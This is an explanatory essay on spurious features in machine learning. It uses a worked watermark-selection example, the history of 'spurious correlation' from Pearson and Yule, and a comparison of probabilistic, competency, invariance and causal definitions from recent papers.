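# Spurious features: formal definitions, and how selection correlates label-independent patterns with labels

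## What is a spurious feature?

A spurious feature is a property of the input that helps a machine learning model predict the right answer on some data, although the model should not rely on it. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a case from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs for training and testing object recognition programs. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag in the lower left corner, and an older type of classifier, which used a statistical summary called Fisher vectors, relied on that tag. When the researchers cut the tag out of horse pictures, the classifier's confidence that they showed a horse fell sharply. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the prediction changed from car to horse. A neural network they trained for the same task relied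 on the horse and rider instead, and removing the tag hardly affected it. Both models had excellent test scores, so the difference could not be detected from the scores alone.

The tag shows where a picture came from and contains no information about what a horse looks like, yet it predicted horses in that collection. We can use probability to explain how a property with no bearing on the answer can come to predict it. It is easiest to start with a made-up example small enough to count by hand.

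### A thousand photographs

Suppose we have 1,000 photographs, 500 of cats and 500 of dogs, and we stamp a watermark on a random half of each set. This gives four cells of 250: watermarked dogs, watermarked cats, unmarked dogs and unmarked cats.

The label is what the model has to predict, here "cat" or "dog". In the preference data that developers use to tune chatbots, the label records which of two responses a judge preferred. A feature is any property that a program can compute from the input, such as the watermark, the brightness of the picture or, in a text, the presence of a particular word. A core feature is one that determines the label or that people mean the model to use, such as the shape of the ears and muzzle.

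The joint probability of two things is the probability that both hold. If we draw one of these photographs at random, the joint probability that it shows a dog and has a watermark is 250/1,000, or 0.25. The conditional probability of one thing given another is the probability of the first among the cases where the second holds. Of the 500 watermarked photographs, 250 show dogs, so the probability of a dog given a watermark, written P(dog | watermark), is 0.5. This is also the probability of a dog among all the photographs. Two variables are independent when learning one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged. Equivalently, they are independent when every joint probability equals the product of the separate ones, as in 0.25 = 0.5 × 0.5. A label-independent pattern is a feature that is independent of the label before anyone selects examples, and the watermark is one by construction.

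Variables that are not independent are correlated in the broad sense, and there are several ways to measure how strongly. The correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. For two yes-or-no variables, it is zero exactly when they are independent. For other variables, it can be zero even when one completely determines the other, as with a number spread evenly around zero and its square. The odds ratio divides the odds of an outcome in one group by the odds in another. The odds of a dog are 250 to 250 among both watermarked and unmarked photographs, so the odds ratio is 1, the value for independence.

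Mutual information measures how many bits one variable reveals about the other. For each combination of feature value a and label value y, take the joint probability, divide it by the product of the separate probabilities, take the logarithm to base 2, and average the results over all combinations:

I(A; Y) = Σ P(a, y) · log₂ [ P(a, y) / (P(a) · P(y)) ]

Here every fraction is 0.25/0.25, every logarithm is zero, and the watermark reveals zero bits about the animal.

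### The same photographs, fewer of them

Now suppose somebody trains the model on 600 of the 1,000, keeping every watermarked dog and every unmarked cat, but only one in five of the watermarked cats and one in five of the unmarked dogs.

| | All 1,000 | The 600 kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Watermarked dogs | 250 | 250 |
| Watermarked cats | 250 | 50 |
| Unmarked dogs | 250 | 50 |
| Unmarked cats | 250 | 250 |
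| P(dog given watermark) | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Correlation coefficient | 0 | 0.67 |
| Odds ratio | 1 | 25 |
| Mutual information | 0 bits | 0.35 bits |

Discarding the 400 photographs changed none of the remaining photographs or their labels, but the rule "say dog if there is a watermark" is now right for 500 of the 600 that remain, or 83%. The rule is right for half of the full thousand, which is no better than chance, and wrong for all 400 discarded photographs. If the 600 had been chosen at random, each cell would have held about 150, and the watermark would have remained about as useless for predicting the label.

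The source distribution is the distribution of examples before any selection, and the selected distribution is the distribution of the examples that somebody kept. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) makes much the same distinction between a "ground-truth" distribution and the distorted view of it that a dataset gives, and stresses that in practice only the distorted view is available. The photograph example is unusual because the table shows both distributions. Someone who had only the right-hand column would see that the watermark predicts dogs rather well.

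Even when a watermark predicts the label, a model need not use it. A model that recognises muzzles without error gains nothing from watermarks. But Steinmann and colleagues report that models tend to use such a shortcut when it is easier to learn than the relevant features, or when the relevant features are noisier.

Researchers build training sets this way to study the problem. *Learning Not to Learn* (2018) starts with a public pool of 25,000 cat and dog photographs, sorts the animals by colour, and leaves out doubtful cases such as dalmatians. From this pool it draws one training set of only bright dogs and dark cats, and another of only dark dogs and bright cats. Brightness perfectly predicts the label in both sets, but in opposite directions. *Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Conditional Adversarial Debiasing* (2021) varies the strength of the correlation.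 Its first training set has no dark-furred dogs or light-furred cats, and the share of dogs that are dark and cats that are light rises in steps of ten percentage points until all are. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, 10% of dark-furred animals are dogs in one set and 90% in another, and only the set at 50% is unbiased. Fur colour is a less clear example than the watermark because it may not have been independent of species in the original pool.

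### Confounders, selection and chance

A feature can be correlated with the label even if neither affects the other. The textbook reason is a confounder, a common cause of both. Suppose the watermark belonged to an agency that mostly photographs dogs. Coming from the agency would then affect both what a picture shows and whether it carries the mark, so watermarks would be correlated with dogs in the source distribution, before any selection. Steinmann and colleagues use the term "world-induced" for correlations that already exist in the ground truth. Their main example is a program that has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Waterbirds appear in front of water more often because the traits that make them waterbirds also influence where they live.

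With selection, the correlation is absent from the source distribution and appears only among the examples that someone kept, as with the 600 photographs. Steinmann and colleagues call this sampling-induced and illustrate it with a dataset in which only the waterbird pictures bear a photographer's signature. The PASCAL horse tags could have come from a confounder or from selection, and the finished collection would look the same. The archive would be a confounder if it dealt mainly in horses and tagged everything, but it would be a case of selection if the archive held all sorts of animals and the collectors happened to take the horses.

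A feature can also match the labels by chance. If a coin toss decides whether each of ten photographs, five of cats and five of dogs, gets a watermark, the watermark will separate the cats from the dogs perfectly about once in 500 tries. But photographs have many properties, and among a thousand independent coin-toss features, about two will separate those ten photographs perfectly. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) uses "spurious correlation" for this effect, in which the largest correlation a sample shows among unrelated variables rises with the number of variables.

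The survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists such sampling noise as one form of selection bias. It is better to keep the two apart, because a chance correlation shrinks as the sample grows, while one produced by selection does not. If somebody continues to keep one watermarked cat in five, a million photographs will show the same odds ratio of 25 as 600 do, with more apparent certainty.

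### From Pearson's bones to machine learning

The statistician Karl Pearson meant something narrower than any of this when he wrote about "spurious correlation" in 1897. Biologists of his day liked to compare indices, which are ratios such as the breadth of a head to its length. Pearson showed that indices with a measurement in common are correlated even when the underlying measurements are not. G. Udny Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* gives an example with three bones. If someone groups the bone measurements in threes at random and divides two of them by the third, the two ratios will probably have a correlation approaching 0.5.

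We can see where the 0.5 comes from by taking logarithms. If the bones measure x, y and z, the logarithms of the two ratios are log x − log z and log y − log z. Suppose log x, log y and log z are independent, each with variance v. The two differences share only log z, so their covariance is v. Each difference has variance 2v, so their correlation is v/2v, or 0.5.

Pearson imagined an imp that shuffles the measurements so that they no longer belong together, and pointed out that the indices would still correlate. Frets (1937), in *The relation of head-length and head-index of Johannsen and the spurious correlation*, did this with real head measurements. He listed the breadths in reverse order, so that each length was paired with a breadth from another head, and calculated the index for each pair. Among men, the correlation between length and index was −0.698 in the scrambled data and −0.426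 in the real data. The arithmetic alone produced a stronger correlation than the one anthropologists had been trying to explain by growth and heredity.

By 1924, as Frets notes, Pearson was defending the term for correlations due to "covering" factors, which sounds closer to a common cause than to a shared divisor. Yule had meanwhile become interested in correlations with no such explanation. Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, compared the share of English marriages held in the Church of England from 1866 to 1911 with the death rate in the same years. The correlation was 0.9512, and by the ordinary test the odds against getting that by chance were many millions to one. Yule rejected the explanation he imagined an enthusiast giving, that both declines were due to the progress of science. He thought the correlation was a fluke that would disappear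 in a much longer record, and he blamed the test, which treats each year as an independent draw when each year resembles the last. To illustrate the problem, he took two identical waves, one a quarter of a cycle behind the other. Their correlation is zero over a full cycle but close to 1 or −1 over most short stretches.

Aldrich (1995), in *Correlations Genuine and Spurious in Pearson and Yule*, credits the two men with the main interpretations of correlation that statisticians used for the next century. The explicitly causal reading of "spurious" is usually traced to a 1954 paper by the social scientist Herbert Simon. In one of Simon's examples, groups with more married people ate less candy, but the relation almost disappeared once age was held constant. In another, married women missed more days of work, but this relation also almost disappeared once hours of housework were held constant.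 Simon called only the candy correlation spurious, because age affects both marriage and candy consumption, whereas marriage leads to absence through housework. Since both correlations change in the same way, deciding which is spurious requires assumptions about what causes what.

In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one, due to chance or to a third variable. Machine learning uses the word more loosely. Ye and colleagues explain that researchers call these correlations spurious because they tend to change when the data change. Other researchers prefer "shortcut" or "Clever Hans effect", after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was reading the questioners' faces. The vocabulary is still unsettled. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) aims to reconcile strands of research that go by different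 names. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), on recordings of patients' speech, refers to "task-irrelevant features that correlate with target labels", a description that does not mention causes.

Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, read 65 papers to find out why researchers called certain correlations spurious. They found four reasons: the correlation was irrelevant to the task, it would not hold in new data, a human would not have used it, or it did harm. One reason can apply without the others. Text inside a picture is often useful to CLIP, a model that learned by matching images to captions, but it does not help in recognising trucks. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) reports that CLIP's accuracy on a set of truck pictures fell from 85.0% to 80.5% when the researchers put a logo on every image.

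A feature can be spurious in the causal sense but not in the practical one. In an example from Bell and Wang, the phase of the moon affects both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night, so the correlation between tides and moonlight is spurious in the statistician's sense. A model that predicted tides from moonlight would still do reasonably well, and would continue to do so as long as the moon exists.

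## Can a spurious feature be defined from the data alone?

A spurious feature can't be defined from the data alone, because the same data can serve two purposes, and a feature that is spurious for one can be essential for the other. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives the example of classifying photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. The water in the background is spurious if we want a program to tell the birds apart by their own characteristics, but relevant if we want it to go by habitat, in which case the birds' characteristics are spurious. The photographs and labels are the same in both cases, and so is every probability we could calculate from them. The survey therefore takes a list of relevant features as given and calls any correlation between the label and a feature not on the list spurious.

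Bell and Wang found that few researchers use a formal criterion to decide whether a correlation is spurious. Of the 287 papers they reviewed, 44% judged a correlation by whether it generalises to new data, 36% by whether it is relevant to the task, and 4% by whether it is causal. They concluded that spuriousness is "rarely a property of the data itself".

Even so, several groups have proposed definitions stated only in terms of probabilities. All of them require information from outside the data, though often less than a full list of relevant features. Below, A is the suspected spurious feature, Y is the label and C is the set of core features, with lowercase letters for their values.

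### Independence in a reference distribution

The plainest definition asks whether the feature is independent of the label in some reference distribution:

P_ref(a, y) = P_ref(a) · P_ref(y), for every a and y

A feature is spurious if it is independent of the label in the reference data but correlated with it in the training data. If the reference is the full thousand cat and dog photographs, the watermark is spurious. Among the 600 photographs that somebody kept, the joint probability of a dog and a watermark is 250/600, or about 0.42, while the product of their separate probabilities is 0.25, so the two are correlated. Someone who took those 600 as the reference would have to call the watermark a legitimate predictor.

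People who train models rarely have the discarded photographs, so some researchers construct a reference instead. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, imagine an ideal distribution in which every combination of label and spurious attribute has equal weight. If p(x | y, a) is the distribution of inputs within one combination and there are K combinations, then

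p_ideal(x) = (1/K) · Σ p(x | y, a)

For the 600 photographs, this gives each of the four cells a total weight of 150. Each watermarked dog and unmarked cat has a weight of 0.6, and each watermarked cat and unmarked dog has a weight of 3.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, use a similar device. They call the unwanted attribute a nuisance, and define the nuisance-randomised distribution as

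p⊥(x, y, a) = p(x | y, a) · p_train(a) · p(y)

The nuisance-randomised distribution keeps the overall shares of labels and attributes and removes only the link between them. With the 600 photographs it gives the same weights as before, because half have watermarks and half show dogs. If only one photograph in ten had a watermark, Zhou and colleagues' ideal distribution would raise that share to a half, while the nuisance-randomised distribution would leave it at a tenth. Puli and colleagues note that the choice makes little difference to their results, as long as every value of the nuisance has nonzero probability.

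Both constructions are limited as definitions because they make any attribute we put into them independent of the label. If we put in the shape of the muzzle instead of the watermark, the resulting population would include dogs with cats' muzzles, with as much weight as dogs with dogs' muzzles, and the muzzle would give no information about the label. The constructions are therefore useful once we have decided that the watermark is spurious, but they cannot help us decide.

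Zhou and colleagues do go a step further, and define what it means for a model's internal representation to contain spurious features. They start from the minimal sufficient statistic, which is the most compressed summary of the input that still keeps everything useful for predicting the label. Call this summary T, and calculate it under the ideal distribution. A representation T′ contains spurious features if

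H_ideal(T′ | T) > 0

where H is the entropy, or the number of bits of uncertainty that remain about T′ when we know T. Knowing which animal a photograph shows leaves the watermark a coin toss, so the remaining uncertainty is one bit and the watermark counts as spurious. Their own example is from language: "Don't worry" and "Be calm" mean the same, but only one contains a negation, so the meaning does not settle whether a negation is present.

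This criterion applies to many features besides watermarks. If every photograph shows clearly which animal it is, the most compressed summary is a single bit, dog or cat. That bit doesn't determine the exact length of the muzzle, so a representation that records muzzle length has positive entropy too. Most people would call muzzle length a core feature recorded in more detail than necessary.

Zhou and colleagues also consider selection that changes how often each input occurs but not the probability of each label given the input. They prove that if the training data still cover every input that occurs under the ideal distribution, the most compressed summary is the same for the training and ideal distributions. The 600 selected photographs include some from all four cells, so with unlimited data of that kind an ideal learner would not need the watermark. If the collector had thrown out every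 watermarked cat and every unmarked dog, the watermark and the muzzle would have separated the animals equally well, and we could not have determined from the remaining data which to use.

### Attributes that do not predict

The survey by Ye and colleagues defines a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label. This is the plain definition, except that it does not state the reference distribution, which matters because the watermark is predictive among the 600 photographs but not in the full thousand.

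Ye and colleagues also require the attribute to occur with more than one label in the training set. One training set in *Learning Not to Learn* had only bright dogs and dark cats, so each brightness level occurred with a single label. Under this definition, brightness would stop counting as spurious once it predicted the label perfectly. Steinmann and colleagues object to the definition on similar grounds, pointing out that a spurious correlation can have a coefficient of one. They argue that a correlation's strength should not decide whether it is spurious.

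Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) use the same phrase in *Spawrious*, a set of about 152,000 computer-generated pictures of four dog breeds against six backgrounds. They describe backgrounds as correlated with the labels but "by definition, not predictive of them". Their formal condition is clearer because it names two distributions. The correlation between a background and a breed must be positive in the training data and negative in the test data. The watermark meets this condition if we train on the 600 photographs and test on the 400 rejects, where every watermark is on a cat, but not if we test on the full thousand, where the correlation is zero.

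### When every single feature is suspect

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take a more radical approach. They describe an input as a list of yes-or-no features x₁, x₂, and so on, with a label that is also yes or no. A competency problem is a task in which

p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5, for every single feature xᵢ

With more than two labels, each label must be equally likely given any single feature. In a task that meets this condition, only combinations of features carry information about the label, so any correlation between a single feature and the label in a dataset is spurious. This applies to every feature, so nobody has to list the suspect ones.

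Gardner and colleagues propose this for language, where context can reverse the effect of almost any word. They argue that a competent speaker would not judge a film review by one word, so a test of competence should not reward a machine for doing so. The definition therefore sets a standard for datasets as much as it describes features. They treat departures from that standard in human data collection separately, modeling them as people rejecting some examples.

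The watermark meets the standard in the thousand photographs and violates it in the 600, as we would want. The muzzle is harder to classify. If "has a dog's muzzle" is a single feature, its correlation with the label is spurious in both collections, but if the features are pixels, a muzzle is a pattern of many features, and a model may use it. So whether the best evidence in the picture counts as spurious depends on how we divide the picture into features. Gardner and colleagues use words as their features, and concede in a footnote that the choice is "admittedly somewhat arbitrary".

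In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) construct a training set of four phrases, each labeled positive or negative. The columns of zeros and ones show how the phrases correspond to two coins.

| Phrase | First coin ("not" = 1, "very" = 0) | Second coin ("bad" = 1, "good" = 0) | Negative? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| very good | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| very bad | 0 | 1 | 1 |
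| not good | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| not bad | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so the set meets the competency standard. A model can still classify every phrase correctly by memorising the word pairs. It would then label "not very good" positive because the phrase contains "very good". Pairs of words and longer combinations should therefore be suspect for the same reason as single words.

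But if we also balance the pairs, each phrase has to occur equally often with both labels, and there is nothing left to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky extend this to any collection of texts, showing that balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text removes all the signal. They leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing would remove the spurious correlations and keep the useful ones. I think this shows that the competency standard needs its "somewhat arbitrary" choice, since applying its reasoning to every combination would rule out learning altogether.

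### Two coins

The table also shows why independence from the label does not prove that a feature is irrelevant. Toss two fair coins and let the label be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. If the first coin is 1, the label is 1 half the time, depending on the second coin, and the same holds if the first coin is 0. So the first coin is independent of the label, and by symmetry the second is too. Together they determine it completely. In terms of mutual information,

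I(first; Y) = 0 bits, I(second; Y) = 0 bits, I(first and second; Y) = 1 bit

By the plain definition, each coin is a label-independent pattern. If biased selection correlated the first coin with the label, we would call that coin spurious, but a model that ignored it could do no better than chance on the original distribution.

*CARMO* (2024), which concerns models that score chatbot answers, defines a spurious criterion as one whose covariance with the score is close to zero. Its example is the use of bullet points in answers to legal questions. Anyone who tests criteria one at a time, as this paper does, has to assume that spurious criteria do not correlate with the score in combination.

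A better condition requires the feature to be independent of the label and the core features jointly:

P(a, y, c) = P(a) · P(y, c), for every a, y and c

This means that A is independent of the label, of the core features, and of the label given the core features. The coins fail this test. Let A be the first coin and C the second. The probability that the coins and the label are all 1 is zero, since two 1s make the label 0, but the product on the right is 1/2 × 1/4, or 1/8. The watermark passes, apart from chance differences, because it was stamped on a random half of the pictures in each set.

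It is not enough for A to add no information about the label once we know C. If someone printed the muzzle's length in the corner of each photograph, the number would add nothing once we had measured the muzzle, but it would be correlated with the label from the start.

The joint condition still depends on a complete list of core features. Suppose we flip three fair coins, record each as 0 or 1, and set the label to 1 if an odd number of them are 1. If we list only the second coin as a core feature, the first is jointly independent of that coin and the label, because the third is still unknown. The first coin therefore passes the test, even though we need all three to predict the label. If we add the third coin to the list, the first correctly fails. With n coins, a check that leaves out even one can miss the pattern, and in a photograph or a page of text nobody knows how many features determine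 the label.

Language has many features that behave like these coins. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) contrasts the name of a film's director with the word "not". Replacing "Spielberg" with another director's name doesn't change the sentiment of a sentence that calls his film brilliant. But if we blank out the "not" in a sentence, it may be impossible to tell whether the sentence contradicts another one. Researchers had called both features spurious because models relied on them too much. When Joshi and colleagues removed features like "not" from a model's internal representation, its performance fell significantly. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses a small grammar to show that negation and adjectives can each be uninformative about sentiment on their own, even when the sentiment depends on both.

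The word "not" therefore remains relevant even in a dataset balanced so that the word occurs equally often with each label. Balancing stops a model from predicting the label from "not" alone, which is usually what people want, but the model still has to take the word into account.

Puli and colleagues found a related problem with continuous variables. In their example, the nuisance a equals k times the label y, plus noise, and k can change between datasets. The model's only inputs are two mixtures, y − a and y + a, each with its own noise. When k is zero, the nuisance is independent of the label, but the best predictor gives more weight to the second mixture because it is less noisy, so the nuisance does not cancel out. If k then changes to −2, the second mixture becomes roughly −y, the opposite of the label.

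Puli and colleagues look for a representation r(x) such that, under the nuisance-randomised distribution, the nuisance and the label are independent given r(x). The sum of the two mixtures meets this condition, because a cancels and leaves 2y plus noise. The unsafe mixture y + a fails it, because someone who also knew a could subtract it and learn more about y. Puli and colleagues prove that predictions from a representation that meets the condition are never worse than predictions that ignore the input, however the link between nuisance and label changes. The proof assumes that nothing else changes and that someone has named the nuisance.

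### Stability across environments

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) try to identify spurious correlations without naming a nuisance variable. They call a correlation spurious if we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past, and they look for evidence of this in data from several environments. An environment is a set of conditions under which data were collected, such as a place, a period or a measuring instrument. If 80% of the cows in photographs from one country stand on green pasture, and 90% of those from another, the link between cows and grass is strong but varies between environments, so a model should discard it.

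Formally, a representation Φ is invariant if a single classifier that takes Φ(x) as its input is optimal in every environment at once. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, give a proof that, for the usual ways of measuring error, this is the same as requiring

E₁[Y | Φ(X) = h] = E₂[Y | Φ(X) = h]

for any two environments and every value h that occurs in both. Here E₁ and E₂ are averages over the two environments. For a single feature and a yes-or-no label, the condition says that P(y | a) must not vary.

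Kamath and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of a well-known experiment on handwritten digits coloured red or green. The label is a fair coin toss. The digit's shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment, while its colour agrees 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. A model trained on the pooled data relies on colour, which predicts the label better than shape in both environments. In a test environment where colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time, that model is right 10% of the time, while a model that relies on shape is still right 75% of the time. Comparing the two training environments shows that colour is unstable without any test data, because its agreement with the label differs between them.

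If a second collector keeps two in five of the watermarked cats and unmarked dogs, where the first kept one in five, then 250 of the second collector's 350 watermarked photographs show dogs. The probability of a dog given a watermark is therefore 0.71 for the second collector, compared with 0.83 for the first. The watermark is unstable, so it correctly counts as spurious under the definition. If the second collector also keeps one in five, the probability is 0.83 in both environments and the watermark counts as stable, although it was independent of the label before either collector selected any photographs. Adding more collectors who keep the same proportions would not change this.

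So someone has to supply environments that differ in the right way. Kamath and colleagues conclude that it is generally impossible to identify which predictors are invariant across a broad class of environments from only a few training environments, although they give conditions under which it can be done. Often the information about environments is missing. The creators of the MNIST digits took handwriting from different writers and conditions and shuffled it so that the training and test sets had similar mixtures. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that shuffling destroys the evidence about which patterns hold across writers.

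Whether a correlation is spurious also depends on which future environments we consider. Arjovsky and colleagues include hypothetical ones, such as an environment in which we switch off the Sun. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023), in *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, count only "natural" changes. They consider a stop sign with chipped edges natural but not a green one, so a model may rely on stop signs being red. Bell and Wang observe that if we required correlations to hold in every conceivable distribution, all of them would be spurious. They add that researchers rarely say which distributions they mean, and that a correlation may hold in photographs from another city but not in those from another continent.

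### "Amazing"

The competency standard and the stability test can classify the same word differently. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of positive and negative film reviews, and 90% of the reviews with the word "amazing" are positive. By the competency standard the correlation is spurious, because the figure should be 50%. But if the figure is 90% in newspapers, on websites and in reviews from twenty years ago, the word passes the stability test. The word would fail if we added a forum whose members mostly use "amazing" sarcastically, so the result again depends on which environments we include.

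Conversely, a feature can meet the competency standard and still be unstable. Puli and colleagues mention that directors' names are associated with positive reviews in periods when their films are popular. If 70% of the reviews that mention a certain director are positive in one decade and 30% in the next, with equal numbers from each, the pooled figure is 50%. The name then meets the standard, even though its association with the label reverses between decades.

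Gardner and colleagues accept that a program meant only to sort reviews should use the word "amazing", but they want to exclude its correlation with the label when the aim is to build or test a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment. Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that understanding requires excluding such correlations. Speakers leave most of the context unsaid, so a reader needs default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive a gift, even though some gifts disappoint. A model trained on a dataset that balanced away every such assumption would have no defaults to use when the context is missing.

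## What do causal definitions add?

A causal definition lets us ask what would happen to the label, or to a model's prediction, if someone changed the feature. Definitions based only on probability describe which things occur together, so they cannot distinguish a feature that accompanies the label from one that helps determine it.

Take the agency from earlier, which mostly photographs dogs and watermarks everything, and suppose it supplied 500 of our thousand photographs, 400 of dogs and 100 of cats. The other 500 photographs, 100 dogs and 400 cats, have no watermark. The probability of a dog given a watermark is then 0.8. But if we stamp all thousand photographs, half of them still show dogs. Stamping them all is an intervention, which means setting a variable to some value regardless of what would normally determine it. The usual notation is "do":

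P(dog | watermark) = 0.8, but P(dog | do(watermark)) = 0.5

*Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors* (Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard definitions. A structural causal model is a list of functions, each of which calculates one variable from its causes and random background factors. An intervention replaces one of these functions with a constant. The resulting probabilities typically differ from ordinary conditional probabilities when two variables have a common cause, as they do here.

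The two also differ for the 600 photographs selected from the original thousand. Of the watermarked ones, 83% show dogs, but if we stamp a watermark on all 600, only half of the watermarked photographs will show dogs. We don't need the 400 discarded photographs to see this, as long as we know that stamping a photograph doesn't change which animal it shows. We can therefore use knowledge of how the data came about instead of the reference distribution.

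A counterfactual describes how a case that has already happened would have turned out if something had been different, such as what a watermarked photograph of a dog would have shown without the watermark. Quinzan and colleagues describe three steps: infer the background factors from what we have observed, change the variable, and recalculate everything else with the same background factors. For the photograph, the result is the same dog in the same pose, without the watermark. Counterfactuals therefore describe the cases that match our observations, rather than a whole population as interventions do.

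### Counterfactual invariance

Programmers often test a model by changing a detail that should not matter, such as "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food", and checking whether the predicted sentiment changes. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turn this kind of test into a definition. They assume an attribute Z that should not influence predictions but may affect the input. For the photographs, Z is the decision to stamp, and the feature is the mark it leaves in the pixels. Let X(z) be the input we would have seen if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. Counterfactual invariance to Z means that the predictor f gives the same output whichever value Z takes:

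f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)), for every z and z′

except perhaps in cases whose total probability is zero. A classifier that looks only at muzzles meets this condition. The horse classifier that relied on source tags does not, since pasting a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed its prediction.

The definition restricts what a model may do with the input, and the cost depends on how the input relates to the label. Veitch and colleagues therefore divide the input into parts according to cause and effect. One of their examples is a program that predicts whether readers will mark a product review as helpful, where Z is the reviewer's sentiment. We might divide a review like this:

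| Part of the review | Does sentiment affect it? | Does it affect helpfulness? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Topic | No | Yes |
| Choice of "great" or "bad" | Yes | No, if readers don't mind the tone |
| Length and detail | Yes, if enthusiastic people write more | Yes |

An invariant predictor can use only what sentiment does not affect, which here is the topic. It has to ignore length and detail, which sentiment does affect, even though readers find detailed reviews more helpful. Veitch and colleagues use an extreme case in a proof, where the label and the attribute are each 0 or 1, and the input is 1 only when both are 1. An input of 1 therefore guarantees that the label is 1. But setting the attribute to 0 always makes the input 0, so an invariant predictor has to give the same prediction for both inputs.

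This problem disappears when the association is what Veitch and colleagues call "purely spurious". If x₀ is the part of the input that Z does not affect, the condition is

P(y | x, z) = P(y | x₀, z)

This condition means that the rest of the input gives no further information about the label once we know x₀ and the attribute. The watermark example meets it, because the marked pixels add nothing once we know what the animal looks like and whether somebody stamped the picture. The sentiment and helpfulness example does not meet it if detail affects helpfulness, because two equally enthusiastic reviews of the same topic can differ in detail.

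In the purely spurious case, the attribute and the label are associated only through something outside the input. Veitch and colleagues allow for two sources of this association, one of which is confounding. For example, people who review books may be more upbeat than people who review clothes, and also quicker to mark reviews as helpful, so product type links sentiment to helpfulness. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) describes the same pattern in AI agents that store records of past tasks, where a common cause can determine both which record the agent retrieves and which action is correct.

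The other possibility is selection. Their example is a training set that includes only films with at least 100 reviews. Suppose there are 100 horror films and 100 romantic comedies, with half of each excellent and half poor. All 50 excellent horror films have at least 100 reviews, and none of the poor ones do. Among the romantic comedies, 40 of the excellent films and 40 of the poor ones have that many. The training set then contains 50 horror films, all excellent, and 80 romantic comedies, half of them excellent. Genre now predicts quality, although it did not among the original 200 films, and the person who set the threshold may not have looked at genre or quality. Part of a model can also do the selecting. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) describes trivial patterns that come to correlate with the label in clean data because one part of a model selects which words another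 part receives.

Veitch and colleagues also used selection alone to make a label-independent pattern predictive of the label. They took 100,000 reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery and randomly assigned each to one of two groups with equal probability. In one group they replaced "the" and "and" with "thexxxxx" and "andxxxxx", and in the other they used the suffix "yyyyy". They then selected reviews so that 30% of those with the "x" suffix were positive, compared with 70% of those with the "y" suffix, which left 13,315 reviews for training. Because they added the suffixes themselves, they could produce an almost perfect counterfactual for any review by swapping one suffix for the other.

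### Pizza and sushi

A feature can predict the label even if changing it never changes the label, and changing a feature that doesn't predict the label can still change the label. Eisenstein shows both with a small grammar that generates restaurant reviews. Each sentence has a food, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective phrase, as in "The pizza / was not / too greasy". The label, positive or negative, depends only on the verb and the adjective.

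The grammar chooses the food and the sentiment together, with a parameter α between −1 and 1:

| | Positive | Negative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pizza | (1 + α)/4 | (1 − α)/4 |
| Sushi | (1 − α)/4 | (1 + α)/4 |

Dividing the top left cell by its row total gives the probability that a pizza review is positive, which is (1 + α)/2. When α is 0.6, 80% of pizza reviews and 20% of sushi reviews are positive. Yet if we change "The pizza was delicious" to "The sushi was delicious", the sentence is still positive, so the food predicts the label although the label does not depend on it. In a town where people prefer sushi, α would be negative and the correlation would reverse.

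The grammar then chooses the wording. A positive sentence has the form "was delicious" with probability β₊ and "wasn't disappointing" otherwise. A negative sentence has the form "was disappointing" with probability β₋ and "wasn't delicious" otherwise. Half of all sentences are positive, whatever the value of α, so we can calculate how well each word predicts the label:

P(positive | "wasn't") = (1 − β₊) / (2 − β₊ − β₋)

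P(positive | "delicious") = β₊ / (1 + β₊ − β₋)

| β₊ | β₋ | Positive, given "wasn't" | Positive, given "delicious" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 25% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 10% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |

In every row, changing "was" to "wasn't" reverses the label, and so does changing "delicious" to "disappointing". But "wasn't" alone doesn't help predict the label when β₊ = β₋, and "delicious" alone doesn't help when β₊ + β₋ = 1. When β₊ and β₋ are both 0.5, neither word alone helps predict the label, but the two words together determine it, like the two coins in the earlier example.

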